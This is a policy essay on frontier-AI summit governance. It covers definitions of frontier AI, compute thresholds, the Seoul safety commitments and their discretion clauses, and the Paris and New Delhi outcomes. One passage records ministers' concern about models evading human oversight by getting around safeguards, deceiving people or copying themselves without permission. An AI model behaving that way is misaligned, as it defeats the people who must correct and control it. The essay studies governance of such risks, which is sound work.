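Suppose that in October 2026 a company releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and it performs about as well as the best model available six months earlier. "Today" in the British text meant October 2023, when GPT-4 was among the best models. The new model is far better than GPT-4, so by that standard it is frontier AI.

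The Seoul wording does not include the word "today", so the date of the comparison is unclear. If "the most advanced models" are the leaders of October 2026, the new model does not match them and may fall outside the definition. A generous reader could say that the most advanced models form a group, and that a model six months behind still belongs to it. A literal reader could fix the comparison at May 2024, when governments published the text, and the model would then qualify easily. The wording also doesn't specify how many models belong to the group or which tests determine membership. Shevlane and colleagues had already written that even an average of capabilities would require many judgement calls about which tests to include and how to weight them.

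Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* gives a newer, broader definition that probably covers the open-weight model in the example. To count for membership purposes, a general-purpose model must outperform every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The open-weight model therefore needs to beat only models that were already in wide use by October 2025. The Forum chose the broader test to include more organisations that could contribute to its work.

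Tying the comparison to 2023 creates the opposite problem. By 2026, small and cheap models can beat GPT-4, so the British wording, read literally, now covers developers whom nobody had in mind at Bletchley. It is therefore sensible to let the standard move somewhat. Anderljung and colleagues gave another reason to do so, which is that society may learn to defend itself against abilities that were once alarming.

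The Seoul standard for frontier AI changes whenever a competitor releases a better model, whether or not anyone's defences have improved. If an open-weight model can help someone build a weapon, it can still do so after a rival overtakes it, and its developer can't recall downloaded copies. A company that stays slightly behind the leader could argue that a promise about frontier AI does not cover its model.

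The moving boundary is still in use in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which defines frontier AI by capability, without a fixed numerical threshold. In its definition, the boundary depends on a system's tools and permissions as well as on technical progress.

### Counting operations instead

Lawmakers have mostly preferred to set a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which a developer can estimate in advance. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Biden's threshold was ten times the EU's, so a model trained with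 5 × 10^25 operations would have exceeded only the EU's.

California's law on frontier models also uses the 10^26 threshold, but its strictest rules apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to a 2026 comparison by the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank. New York and Illinois now use similar language.

Anderljung and colleagues had mentioned 10^26 as an example of a possible threshold three months before Biden's order, but that does not prove that officials took the figure from their paper. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that a training run of that size would cost about $100 million or more in computing power alone. They wanted a clear exemption for anything smaller so that the rules would not burden small companies and academics.

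The advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can check it before training starts. With a relative definition, nobody can be sure whether a model qualifies until it has been built and tested. The disadvantage of a compute threshold is that training methods improve, so developers get more capable models from the same number of operations each year. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold over time to compensate. They also noted that one developer could release an open model just under the threshold and another could train it further, which would create a loophole.

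Export controls on computers show how quickly such a number can go out of date. In the 1990s the United States set the threshold for "high-performance computers" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, officials had to revise it six times within a decade as ordinary machines became faster, and the controls still grew less effective.

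A compute threshold might also miss the open-weight model in the example. Its developer could have caught up without much compute through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Center for Data Innovation reports that New York's law originally covered distilled models, but that amendments in March 2026 removed that provision.

### Does the definition keep out smaller rivals?

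Britain's 2023 definition of frontier AI was too narrow to cover start-ups with modest models or most companies that build products on other people's models, so it was a poor way to shut out small companies. If the established developers had wanted to burden their rivals, a broad category such as foundation models would have served them better.

The exception is a company that is catching up. A relative definition covers it once its model matches the leading ones, which is also when it becomes a serious competitor. That could matter if frontier status brought expensive legal duties, since an established company would already have the staff and revenue to meet them, but the summit definition brought no such duties.

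### Does it leave out the wrong harms?

Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argues that people should reject the term "frontier AI" because it draws attention to hypothetical dangers from future models and away from the harm that ordinary AI is already doing. Helfrich says this suits companies that would rather discuss the future. Sanders and Schneier also object to the metaphor, arguing that throughout American history, talk of a frontier has given people permission to exploit whatever lay beyond it.

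Scientific American lists harms that AI already causes: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. Before the summit, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Tech Monitor he was concerned that the government had narrowed the meeting's remit to the risks of "so-called 'frontier AI'".

The definition explains only some of these omissions. It excludes face recognition that leads to a wrongful arrest, because that is a narrow system. But it would cover a chatbot that invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, if the chatbot runs on one of the most advanced models. The summit left out that kind of harm because the government separately chose to discuss only misuse (such as help with biological or cyber attacks) and loss of control over advanced systems.

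Officials explained that choice in their introduction to the summit. They accepted that bias, misinformation and job losses were serious, but thought existing processes could deal with them better. They named the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, along with Britain's own plans for AI regulation. The summit had room for only about 100 people, and they did not want to duplicate work elsewhere. These are reasonable grounds for limiting the agenda of a two-day meeting, but they are less convincing as grounds for leaving discrimination out of safety tests for frontier models, because the same pre-release tests can cover several kinds of harm. Birtwistle similarly said that pre-release testing could help with hypothetical risks while "also keeping people safe in the here-and-now".

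The American commitments suggest that the companies did not insist on the narrower agenda, though they may have welcomed it. In July all seven publicly promised the White House that they would test new models for societal risks "such as bias and discrimination", and for their ability to help with weapons and hacking. The British government set the societal risks aside a few months later.

*AI Safety* (2024) takes technology executives' enthusiasm for AI safety as a sign that the idea does not threaten their dominance and may give them cover to carry on as before. That is possible, but Carpenter and Moss warn against this kind of inference from motive.

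Defenders of the frontier category reply that its risks are different. Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and models can spread quickly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that only a few firms build these systems, so a government can oversee them without hiring thousands of officials, and that society is least prepared for what happens at the frontier. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends thinking ahead in this way, provided that people consider only futures they can reasonably understand from what they know now.

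These arguments justify special rules for a small group of developers, but they don't justify having only voluntary ones, as the people who made the case in July 2023 had said. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues, in *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest*, contrast the talk of a historic turning point with the results, which were mostly voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and "light-touch" safety institutes. Anderljung returned to the subject two years later in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), which noted that Britain had held the summit but refrained from regulating frontier development. The government elected in 2024 had promised to fill that gap but had not yet done so when they wrote.

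## How were the Seoul commitments written, and what do they require?

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to assess severe risks from their frontier models and to decide in advance how much risk would be intolerable. If they could not keep a model's risks below that level, they would not develop or release the model. Each company also promised to publish, before the next summit in France, a safety framework explaining how it would do this.

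Neither government appears to have published a record of the negotiations, so outsiders cannot tell who wrote the first draft or what the companies changed. Much of the content repeats promises that leading companies had already made to the White House. The idea of stopping at a threshold came from METR and from policies that three of the companies had already adopted. Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

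### Who signed, and what governments endorsed

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the 16 companies, which came from six countries. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

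Four more companies joined in February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, named them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. The last two are Chinese. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, did not join, but in December 2024 it and 16 other Chinese companies signed a domestic set of commitments. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found these very similar to the Seoul text, with promises on red-teaming and transparency in much the same language. (The Seoul AI Business Pledge is a different document, which Google, OpenAI, Samsung and others adopted at a side event, according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024).)

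Britain and South Korea, which hosted the summit, did more to endorse the commitments than most of the other governments there. In the Seoul Declaration, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the European Union wrote only that they "note" the commitments. In diplomatic language that is weaker than "welcome", the word they used in the next paragraph for their own statement on safety research. Ministers of 27 countries issued a longer statement the following day that did not mention the commitments. Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister, said the commitments set "a precedent for global standards on AI safety". The charge that governments lent their authority to the companies' promises therefore applies mainly to the two hosts.

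### Who wrote the text

The only direct evidence of how the commitments were drafted is a few remarks in the British press release. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, welcomed commitments "established by global AI companies in collaboration with the governments" of the two host countries. By his account, the companies were the main authors and the governments were their partners. Others quoted in the release gave the governments more credit. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, thanked them for their "leadership developing a framework", and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, admired their "leadership in establishing these commitments".

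All three were congratulating their partners, not trying to give an exact account of the drafting. Their remarks are reasonable evidence that both companies and officials took part, but they do not reliably show who proposed what. Chris Meserole, who ran the Frontier Model Forum, said only that the Forum looked forward to putting the commitments into practice.

Official labels do not help either, because they reflect how a website sorts its documents. The British government filed its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), under "Guidance", although it contains promises by companies. The editors of the AGORA database classed the same text as a proposal by a private-sector company.

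The companies had access to the people organising the summits. Ritchie and colleagues recount that in May 2023 the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Sunak and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on AI governance. The idea did not start with the companies, since a House of Lords committee had suggested something similar in 2018. The meeting also took place a year before Seoul and is not evidence about the wording agreed there.

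Comparison with older documents gives firmer evidence about the content, though it can't show who put it in. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), opens with a paragraph in which the companies affirm eight "current best practices". These match the eight White House commitments of July 2023 one for one, in the same order and in much the same words, including the promise to develop AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges. Nine of the 16 companies had already made these promises: the original seven, plus Cohere and IBM, which joined in September 2023. According to the British press release, the Seoul text built on the American commitments and on a code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process.

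The companies narrowed one of the eight. In Seoul they promised red-teaming only for "severe and novel threats". They had told the White House they would test for societal risks, but in Seoul they promised only to research them.

The numbered paragraphs that follow, with their thresholds and promise to stop, resemble the policies METR had proposed. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, described the Seoul commitments as asking for "a very similar set of ideas", but did not claim that METR had drafted them. Ritchie and colleagues write that the frameworks promised in Seoul were inspired by those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

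Ritchie and Anderljung were well placed to know, because they worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which lent staff to the British technology department and to the AI Safety Institute during 2024. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records that its people attended the Seoul summit and later advised companies on their frameworks, but does not mention any role in writing the commitments. The officials, companies and researchers working on these policies were in regular contact, so an idea could easily have reached the text by several routes at once.

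The British guidance of October 2023 recommended notice to the authorities before training, reports of security incidents and near misses, and outside checks on training data. The Seoul text leaves out all three. The companies may have refused them. Officials may also have left them out from the start, because they wanted a text that Samsung, Meta and Zhipu could all sign or because it is harder to get companies to promise something than to recommend it. If an early draft included notice before training and a later one dropped it, that would be the kind of evidence that Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture calls for. Without the drafts, the comparison shows only that companies promised less than officials had recommended seven months earlier.

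### The eight paragraphs

The numbered paragraphs are grouped under three "outcomes". Paragraphs I to V cover managing risk, VI covers accountability inside the company, and VII and VIII cover openness to outsiders. No regulator, auditor or court is assigned to decide whether a company has complied. In practice each company judges itself, and outsiders can judge it only from what it chooses to publish.

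| Paragraph | What the company promises | Role of outsiders | Where the company has discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release | Evaluators and governments may supply test results | Assessment before and during training, and use of outside results, only "as appropriate" |
| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close its models are | Trusted actors give "input" on the thresholds | Governments give input "as appropriate" |
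| III | Explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | None | It chooses the safeguards |
| IV | Set out what it will do at a threshold, and stop if safeguards cannot work | None | It follows processes it "intends" to follow and assesses the remaining risk itself |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | None, though it should take account of international standards | No amount or measure of progress |
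| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | None | Resources need only be "sufficient" |
| VII | Publish how it is carrying out paragraphs I to VI | The public, with more detail for trusted actors | Exceptions for risk and for commercial information |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in its risk assessments | Whatever role the company gives them | "If at all" |

Paragraph I sets only one fixed time for assessing a model's risks, which is before deployment. It calls for earlier testing only as appropriate, so a company could test only the finished model and argue that earlier testing was not appropriate. This matters because a model can do harm before its release, for example if someone steals it or if the company's own staff use it. The companies should also consider results from independent evaluators and their home governments, but again only as appropriate.

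"Home government" means the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. For most of the signatories that is the United States, and for Zhipu it is China. Britain co-hosted the summit and had founded the first AI safety institute, but none of the original 16 signatories had its headquarters there. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American. The government of Abu Dhabi owns the Technology Innovation Institute, so advice from that company's home government would hardly be an outside check.

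A company could claim to have met paragraphs V and VI by hiring a few risk specialists and putting a manager in charge, so it would be hard to show that it had broken either. Paragraph III is more useful because it requires a company to write down its planned safeguards, including protection for the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy). Readers can then see whether the company has a plan, even if they can't check whether it works.

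The transparency promise in paragraph VII has two exceptions. A company may withhold information that would increase risk, which is sensible because a detailed account of how a model helped design a toxin could help an attacker. It may also withhold information if publication would "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The text leaves the company to weigh its own commercial interest against the benefit to society, even though it has the most to lose from disclosure. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* pointed out this limit on the day of the announcement. Companies are still supposed to share the withheld details with trusted actors such as governments, but only "as appropriate", so no government is sure of receiving them.

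Under Paragraph VIII, a company can consult no one outside it, as long as it publishes that fact. The disclosure is still useful, because a company may not want to admit publicly that no outsider has checked its work, and because customers and journalists can compare companies' answers.

The companies also have discretion under the text before the numbered paragraphs, where they wrote that their approaches "may evolve", provided that they tell the public about changes and give reasons. Some freedom of this kind is necessary, since methods of testing models were changing quickly. But a company whose new model approaches a threshold can raise the threshold, publish an explanation and still comply with the commitments.

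### How the thresholds and the promise to stop work

Under paragraphs II to IV, a company first sets the threshold at which it would consider severe risk intolerable without adequate safeguards. It then tests its models to see how close they are to that threshold. If a model reaches it, the company adds safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. It may continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that this risk stays below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, it must "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

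According to the notes to the text, companies can define thresholds by a model's abilities, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place or by how people will use the model. Good safeguards can bring a model back below a threshold based on risk, but not below one based on ability, because a model that can explain how to make a weapon still has that knowledge after the company trains it to refuse such questions. Crossing an ability threshold therefore only warns the company that the model needs safeguards. The promise to keep risks "below the thresholds" makes sense for these thresholds only if the company also decides how much protection is enough for each ability.

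Suppose two companies have equally capable models. Company A sets its threshold at the ability to guide someone without scientific training through making a known biological weapon. Company B sets its threshold at the ability to help an expert invent a new one. Tests show that both models can guide the untrained person, and users can easily get around both sets of safeguards. Company A must withhold its model, but Company B can release its own without breaking its promise, because that model has not reached the threshold Company B chose.

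Paragraph II makes such differences somewhat harder to hide by asking companies to explain how they decided on their thresholds and to give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. The notes add that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. An outsider could therefore see that Company B had chosen a much more permissive threshold and criticise the company for it, but could not accuse it of breaking the commitments, because they set no minimum.

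*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls the promise to stop a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. The wording is strong in one respect, because the companies made no exception for competition. A company that kept strictly to it would have to stop even if a rival did not. By contrast, Painter explained that METR's original proposal had an escape clause, which let a company continue if it believed that AI elsewhere had already made the risk intolerably high and that stopping would make things worse. The company would then have to notify the authorities and call for the state to intervene.

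But commercial pressure can affect a company earlier, when it chooses the threshold, designs the tests and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Managers who want to release a model can influence all three decisions. The text also does not require a company to tell anyone promptly that a model has reached a threshold. The promise would hardly restrain a company unless it had set a clear and cautious threshold.

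### What was already practice, and for whom it was new

Before the summit, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed policies of this kind, as METR noted in August 2024.

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and a model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI would score each model low, medium, high or critical in each category, before and after adding safeguards. A model would score high on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for example, if it enabled someone with basic training in a relevant field to create one. An internal safety group would advise OpenAI's leaders, who would make the decisions, and the board could overrule them.

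Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. The framework defined "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards, and the company aimed to implement it by early 2025. By mid-May the companies had probably seen the wording they were about to agree to, so the framework and the summit text could each have influenced the other. OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's policy are more likely sources for the summit text because they were already five and eight months old, respectively.

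| | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, machine-learning research | "Severe risks", with no list |
| Thresholds | Four levels in each category | Critical capability levels in each area | Whatever each company decides |
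| Timing of tests | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, among other times | Aim of testing at every sixfold increase, and every three months of further training on a finished model | Before release, and at other times "as appropriate" |
| If safeguards fall short | No release above medium, no further development above high | Pause release or development, or take other steps such as more precise tests | No development or release |

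The Seoul text is far less specific than either company's framework. METR described the three existing policies as expanding on the text's "high-level objectives", and a company could meet those objectives with a much less detailed document than OpenAI's. The commitments mostly confirmed what the three companies with policies were already doing, which is close to ratifying it. The additions were modest: seeking government input on thresholds where appropriate, explaining how the companies had chosen those thresholds, and describing outsiders' role.

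The promise to stop may have been stricter than OpenAI's own rule, which let the company keep developing a model that scored "high" after safeguards, but not release it. Under the Seoul text, a company should neither develop nor release a model whose risks it cannot keep below the threshold. OpenAI could reconcile the two by counting only a "critical" score as intolerable during development, since the text does not rule out separate thresholds for development and release.

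The other 13 companies still had to write a framework, choose thresholds and say when they would stop, within about nine months. Seven of them (G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu) had not joined the White House commitments, so the eight basic practices were also new promises for them. Zhipu's signature was a particular success for the hosts because no Chinese company had signed the White House commitments.

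The promise was harder to keep for Meta, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute because they published models for anyone to download. They could not withdraw such a model or stop users from removing its safeguards, so only their judgement before release mattered. In the government's press release, Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, praised the company's open model, Llama 3, and its open safety tools, but did not mention thresholds or withholding a model.

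Governments thus obtained a deadline, a common outline and a promise to stop, which most of the signatories had never made before. This could change what those companies did only if they published frameworks, and eight of the eventual 20 signatories had not done so by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

### The thresholds that governments planned to develop

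On 22 May, the second day of the summit, 27 countries and the European Union issued the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without safeguards. China took part in the day's discussions but did not sign.

In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan said that companies had committed to set the risk thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". Governments would therefore use their thresholds to identify dangers, but each company would still decide how much of a danger was intolerable after it had added safeguards.

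The ministers were more specific than the companies about which abilities worried them. They named two:

- giving meaningful help to non-state groups, such as terrorists, that want to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons;
- evading human oversight, for example by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

They did not say how much help counts as "meaningful", or which tests would show that a model could evade oversight, so they listed concerns without setting thresholds. If governments had agreed that guiding an untrained person through making a known biological weapon was a severe risk, Company B in the earlier example would have found it hard to defend its more permissive threshold. Companies had promised to align their thresholds with international agreements that bind their home governments, and a shared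 threshold could have given them something specific to align with.

Donelan's department announced that countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' statement used more cautious wording, an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France, so a government could fulfil its part by discussing a proposal and rejecting it.

There is no sign that the governments agreed on a shared threshold. Their February 2025 Paris statement did not contain one. Most of the visible work between the Seoul and Paris summits came from researchers and companies. GovAI helped the OECD with a survey on thresholds for advanced AI. In November 2024 it held a conference with the British safety institute, where 100 people from companies, universities and civil society discussed safety frameworks and heard presentations on 51 papers. GovAI's plans for 2025 still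 included research on how developers should set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) addressed the same problem in March, a month after the Paris summit.

The difficulty was partly scientific. The ministers wrote that they needed more data about certain risks, and nobody had a reliable way to turn a test score into the probability of an attack. But governments regularly set safety limits under uncertainty, and they could have begun with a provisional threshold for biological weapons. Because they agreed on none, companies had no common standard to meet and continued to set their own thresholds.

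### Whether promises were enough

In the British government's press release, Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models. He added that the voluntary commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". In the same release, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, one of the signatories, thought the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Christina Montgomery of IBM, another signatory, called for "effective regulation coupled with corporate accountability".

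Fran Bennett, the interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told the Guardian that "companies determining what is safe and what is dangerous", and then choosing what to do about it, was "problematic", as TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. Bennett was pointing to decisions that a regulator would have to take over from the companies, which is compatible with Bengio's view of their promises as a useful first step.

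According to Ritchie and colleagues, the British government wrote in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, that it expected all jurisdictions to want mandatory rules for the most capable AI eventually, but considered its existing approach sufficient for the moment. After the Seoul announcement, Computer Weekly asked Donelan's department when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether the voluntary ones were enough. A spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and gave no date.

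## Did the Paris and New Delhi summits add rules or more pledges?

Neither the Paris summit nor the New Delhi summit placed a binding duty on any company. The Seoul summit had left work on safety frameworks and shared risk thresholds to the Paris summit in February 2025, but the leaders' statement from Paris assessed no framework and set no threshold. The New Delhi summit, a year later, produced two new company pledges, on sharing data about how people use AI and on testing models in more languages. The leading companies were already doing much of both.

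### The Paris statement

Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the statement, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission, according to the text on the Canadian prime minister's website. The signatories listed six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation, good jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. Under innovation, they wanted to encourage development while "avoiding market concentration".

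The leading AI companies had no reason to ask for those words, so they probably did not dictate the statement. But it doesn't burden them either, since it proposes no closer review of mergers and no obligation to share data or computing power. The closest it comes to a practical step is a platform and incubator for "public interest AI", which would support projects with data, computing power, skilled people and money. With enough funding, that could make smaller developers less dependent on the largest firms. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and planned a network of observatories to study its effects on work.

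On safety, the leaders praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They did not say which companies had published a framework or ask the companies for anything further. The timetable partly explains this. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that EU member states had approved the statement by 6 February, four days before the summit opened. Companies had until the summit to publish, so the drafters could hardly have judged the results. The leaders could still have asked a body such as the new network of national safety institutes to review the frameworks afterwards.

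The closest thing to a review came from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. On 7 February it launched a system for companies to report how they follow the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD publishes the reports and looks for patterns across them. Reporting is voluntary, and companies describe their own conduct.

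Companies also had seats in the summit's working group on AI governance, but they were a small minority. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's chairs, Singh and Verdier, gives its membership as 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. The group spent seven months identifying where its members agreed on subjects including safety frameworks. The membership figures don't show whose arguments prevailed, but the group's job was to describe the options for governing AI, not to choose between them.

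### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The two governments that refused to sign the Paris statement were the United States and the United Kingdom, according to Business Standard. A British government spokesperson said at the time that the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did too little on national security. Both complaints apply equally to the New Delhi Declaration, which Britain endorsed a year later, so they probably don't fully explain Britain's refusal.

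The American refusal is easier to understand from the two texts than from officials' remarks. Vice President JD Vance complained in Paris of "hand-wringing about safety", according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), but safety took up only one short paragraph of the statement. The signatories also promised to help start a global dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel under the United Nations. That promise was probably a bigger obstacle than the safety paragraph, because the Trump administration has criticised multilateral organisations and left several of them.

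### The New Delhi Declaration

The United States, China and Britain all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The first count of endorsements, on 21 February 2026, was 88 countries and international organisations, and the total reached 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The full text differs from the Paris statement on several relevant points (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026).

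| | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed by the US and UK | No | Yes |
| Market concentration | Something to avoid | No mention |
| Safety | One paragraph, praising the first two summits | "Security" and trust, but never "safety" or "risk" |
| Companies' own measures | "Note" the earlier commitments | Recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" |
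| United Nations | Support for a dialogue and a scientific panel | No mention |
| Uses of the word "voluntary" | 1 | 10 |

The declaration has seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and access to AI. Under almost every theme, the governments "take note of" or "recognise" some voluntary product, such as a library of successful uses of AI or a handbook on training workers. Another is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which the declaration only takes note of and calls "voluntary and non-binding". *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, nevertheless describes the charter as committing nations to widen affordable access.

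New Delhi's phrase about industry-led measures is the clearest support for self-regulation in either summit's text. At Seoul, leaders had only noted one particular set of promises. In New Delhi, governments called voluntary industry measures important in general, though the same sentence also recognises "appropriate policy frameworks" that serve the public interest. The sentence names no measure or company, so it gives companies political support without approving anything specific.

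Michael Kratsios, the White House official who led the American delegation, told the summit that the US would "totally reject global governance of AI". Brookings took the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept cooperation as long as it is voluntary. That reading fits the wording well. It also suggests that American support depended on leaving out firm duties, since the United States would probably have refused again to sign a text that included them.

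### The two company pledges

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, announced the New Delhi commitments on 19 February. The Asia Group lists eleven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani, Sarvam and Soket. Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names the same companies except Amazon and Cohere. All seven foreign companies had signed the Seoul commitments. Neither list includes the other 13 Seoul signatories, among them every Chinese signatory and Mistral, whose chief executive gave a keynote speech at the summit.

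In the first pledge, companies promise that by the next summit they will publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems. That means counting types of conversation without identifying anyone. Suppose a company finds that a fifth of its conversations in India concern programming, double the share a year earlier. A ministry could use that figure to plan training courses. But it would not learn whether any programmer had lost a job, and it could not check the figure, because only the company holds the conversations.

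Two of the signatories had already published this kind of research. Anthropic launched its Economic Index in February 2025, a year before the summit. It sorts conversations with Claude by the occupational tasks they resemble and reports how common each kind is. In September 2025, OpenAI and academic economists published *How People Use ChatGPT*, which used software to classify about 1.5 million conversations and found that more than 70 per cent of messages were unrelated to work. Both companies can keep the pledge by continuing to publish such research, but any signatory that had kept its data private would have to start.

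The second pledge is to improve how companies test their models in different languages and cultures, especially those of poorer countries. Companies had already begun this work too. Anthropic had started a company-wide effort on Indian languages about six months before the summit, according to The Decoder's *At New Delhi summit, India pushes for a global AI commons*, and OpenAI had released IndQA, a test of knowledge about Indian culture in Indian languages, in November 2025. Sarvam launched a model for 22 Indian languages at the summit, and would almost certainly have had to test it in those languages to sell it.

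The companies also had commercial reasons to make both promises. Fortune reported that India had become Anthropic's second-largest market, and OpenAI was giving Indian users a free year of a subscription that normally cost a few dollars a month. A model that works badly in Hindi or Tamil loses customers there. Better tests could also make models safer, since safeguards that work in English sometimes fail in other languages, but the pledge is about making models useful and reliable for more people.

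The Indian government obtained a deadline for the usage data and brought in four domestic companies. The Asia Group expects signatories to report progress through channels such as the OECD's, which would put their answers in one place. But the companies may choose their own tools and evaluation methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*, and no authority will rule on whether they have done enough. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the New Delhi pledges come closer to pure ratification than the Seoul commitments did, because Seoul named a situation in which a company must withhold a model, while nothing in the New Delhi pledges could delay a release.

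Some people at the summit found that disappointing. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, told Fortune that delegates had talked in the corridors about child safety, national security and loss of control, but that none of it reached the official outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, thought any commitments at all were a good sign and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

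### Explanations other than company influence

India had its own reasons for changing the summit's focus. It was the first host from the developing world, and it wanted AI in its clinics, farms and schools. With 22 official languages, it also had reason to want AI that works in all of them, regardless of any industry lobbying. It admitted some 300,000 people, by Brookings' count, to open up the debate. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, welcomed the emphasis on welfare and happiness and said no summit in the West would have had such a slogan.

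The hosts were also competing for investment, including data centres, which gave them a reason to avoid new rules even before any company asked them to. Perrigo described both Paris and New Delhi as trade fairs as much as diplomatic meetings, and Vaishnaw said he expected more than $200 billion of investment within two years.

Most governments also had little power to insist on rules. Nearly all frontier systems come from companies in the United States, and a few come from China. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that, because of this, nothing forces those two countries into a global conversation. If the United States refuses binding rules, other governments can regulate access to their own markets, but they cannot make a summit declaration legally binding on American developers.

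American opposition to global rules doesn't entirely rule out company influence on the New Delhi text. If companies helped persuade the Trump administration to reject such rules, they could have shaped the text without meeting any Indian officials. Evidence for that would have to come from lobbying records in Washington or accounts by people who took part in the decision, not from the summit texts.

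### What the move to adoption does to the charge of capture

Nidhi Singh writes in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie Endowment collection, that by the New Delhi summit the main concern had become "diffusion, adoption, and development outcomes". This change supports one version of the capture argument and weakens another.

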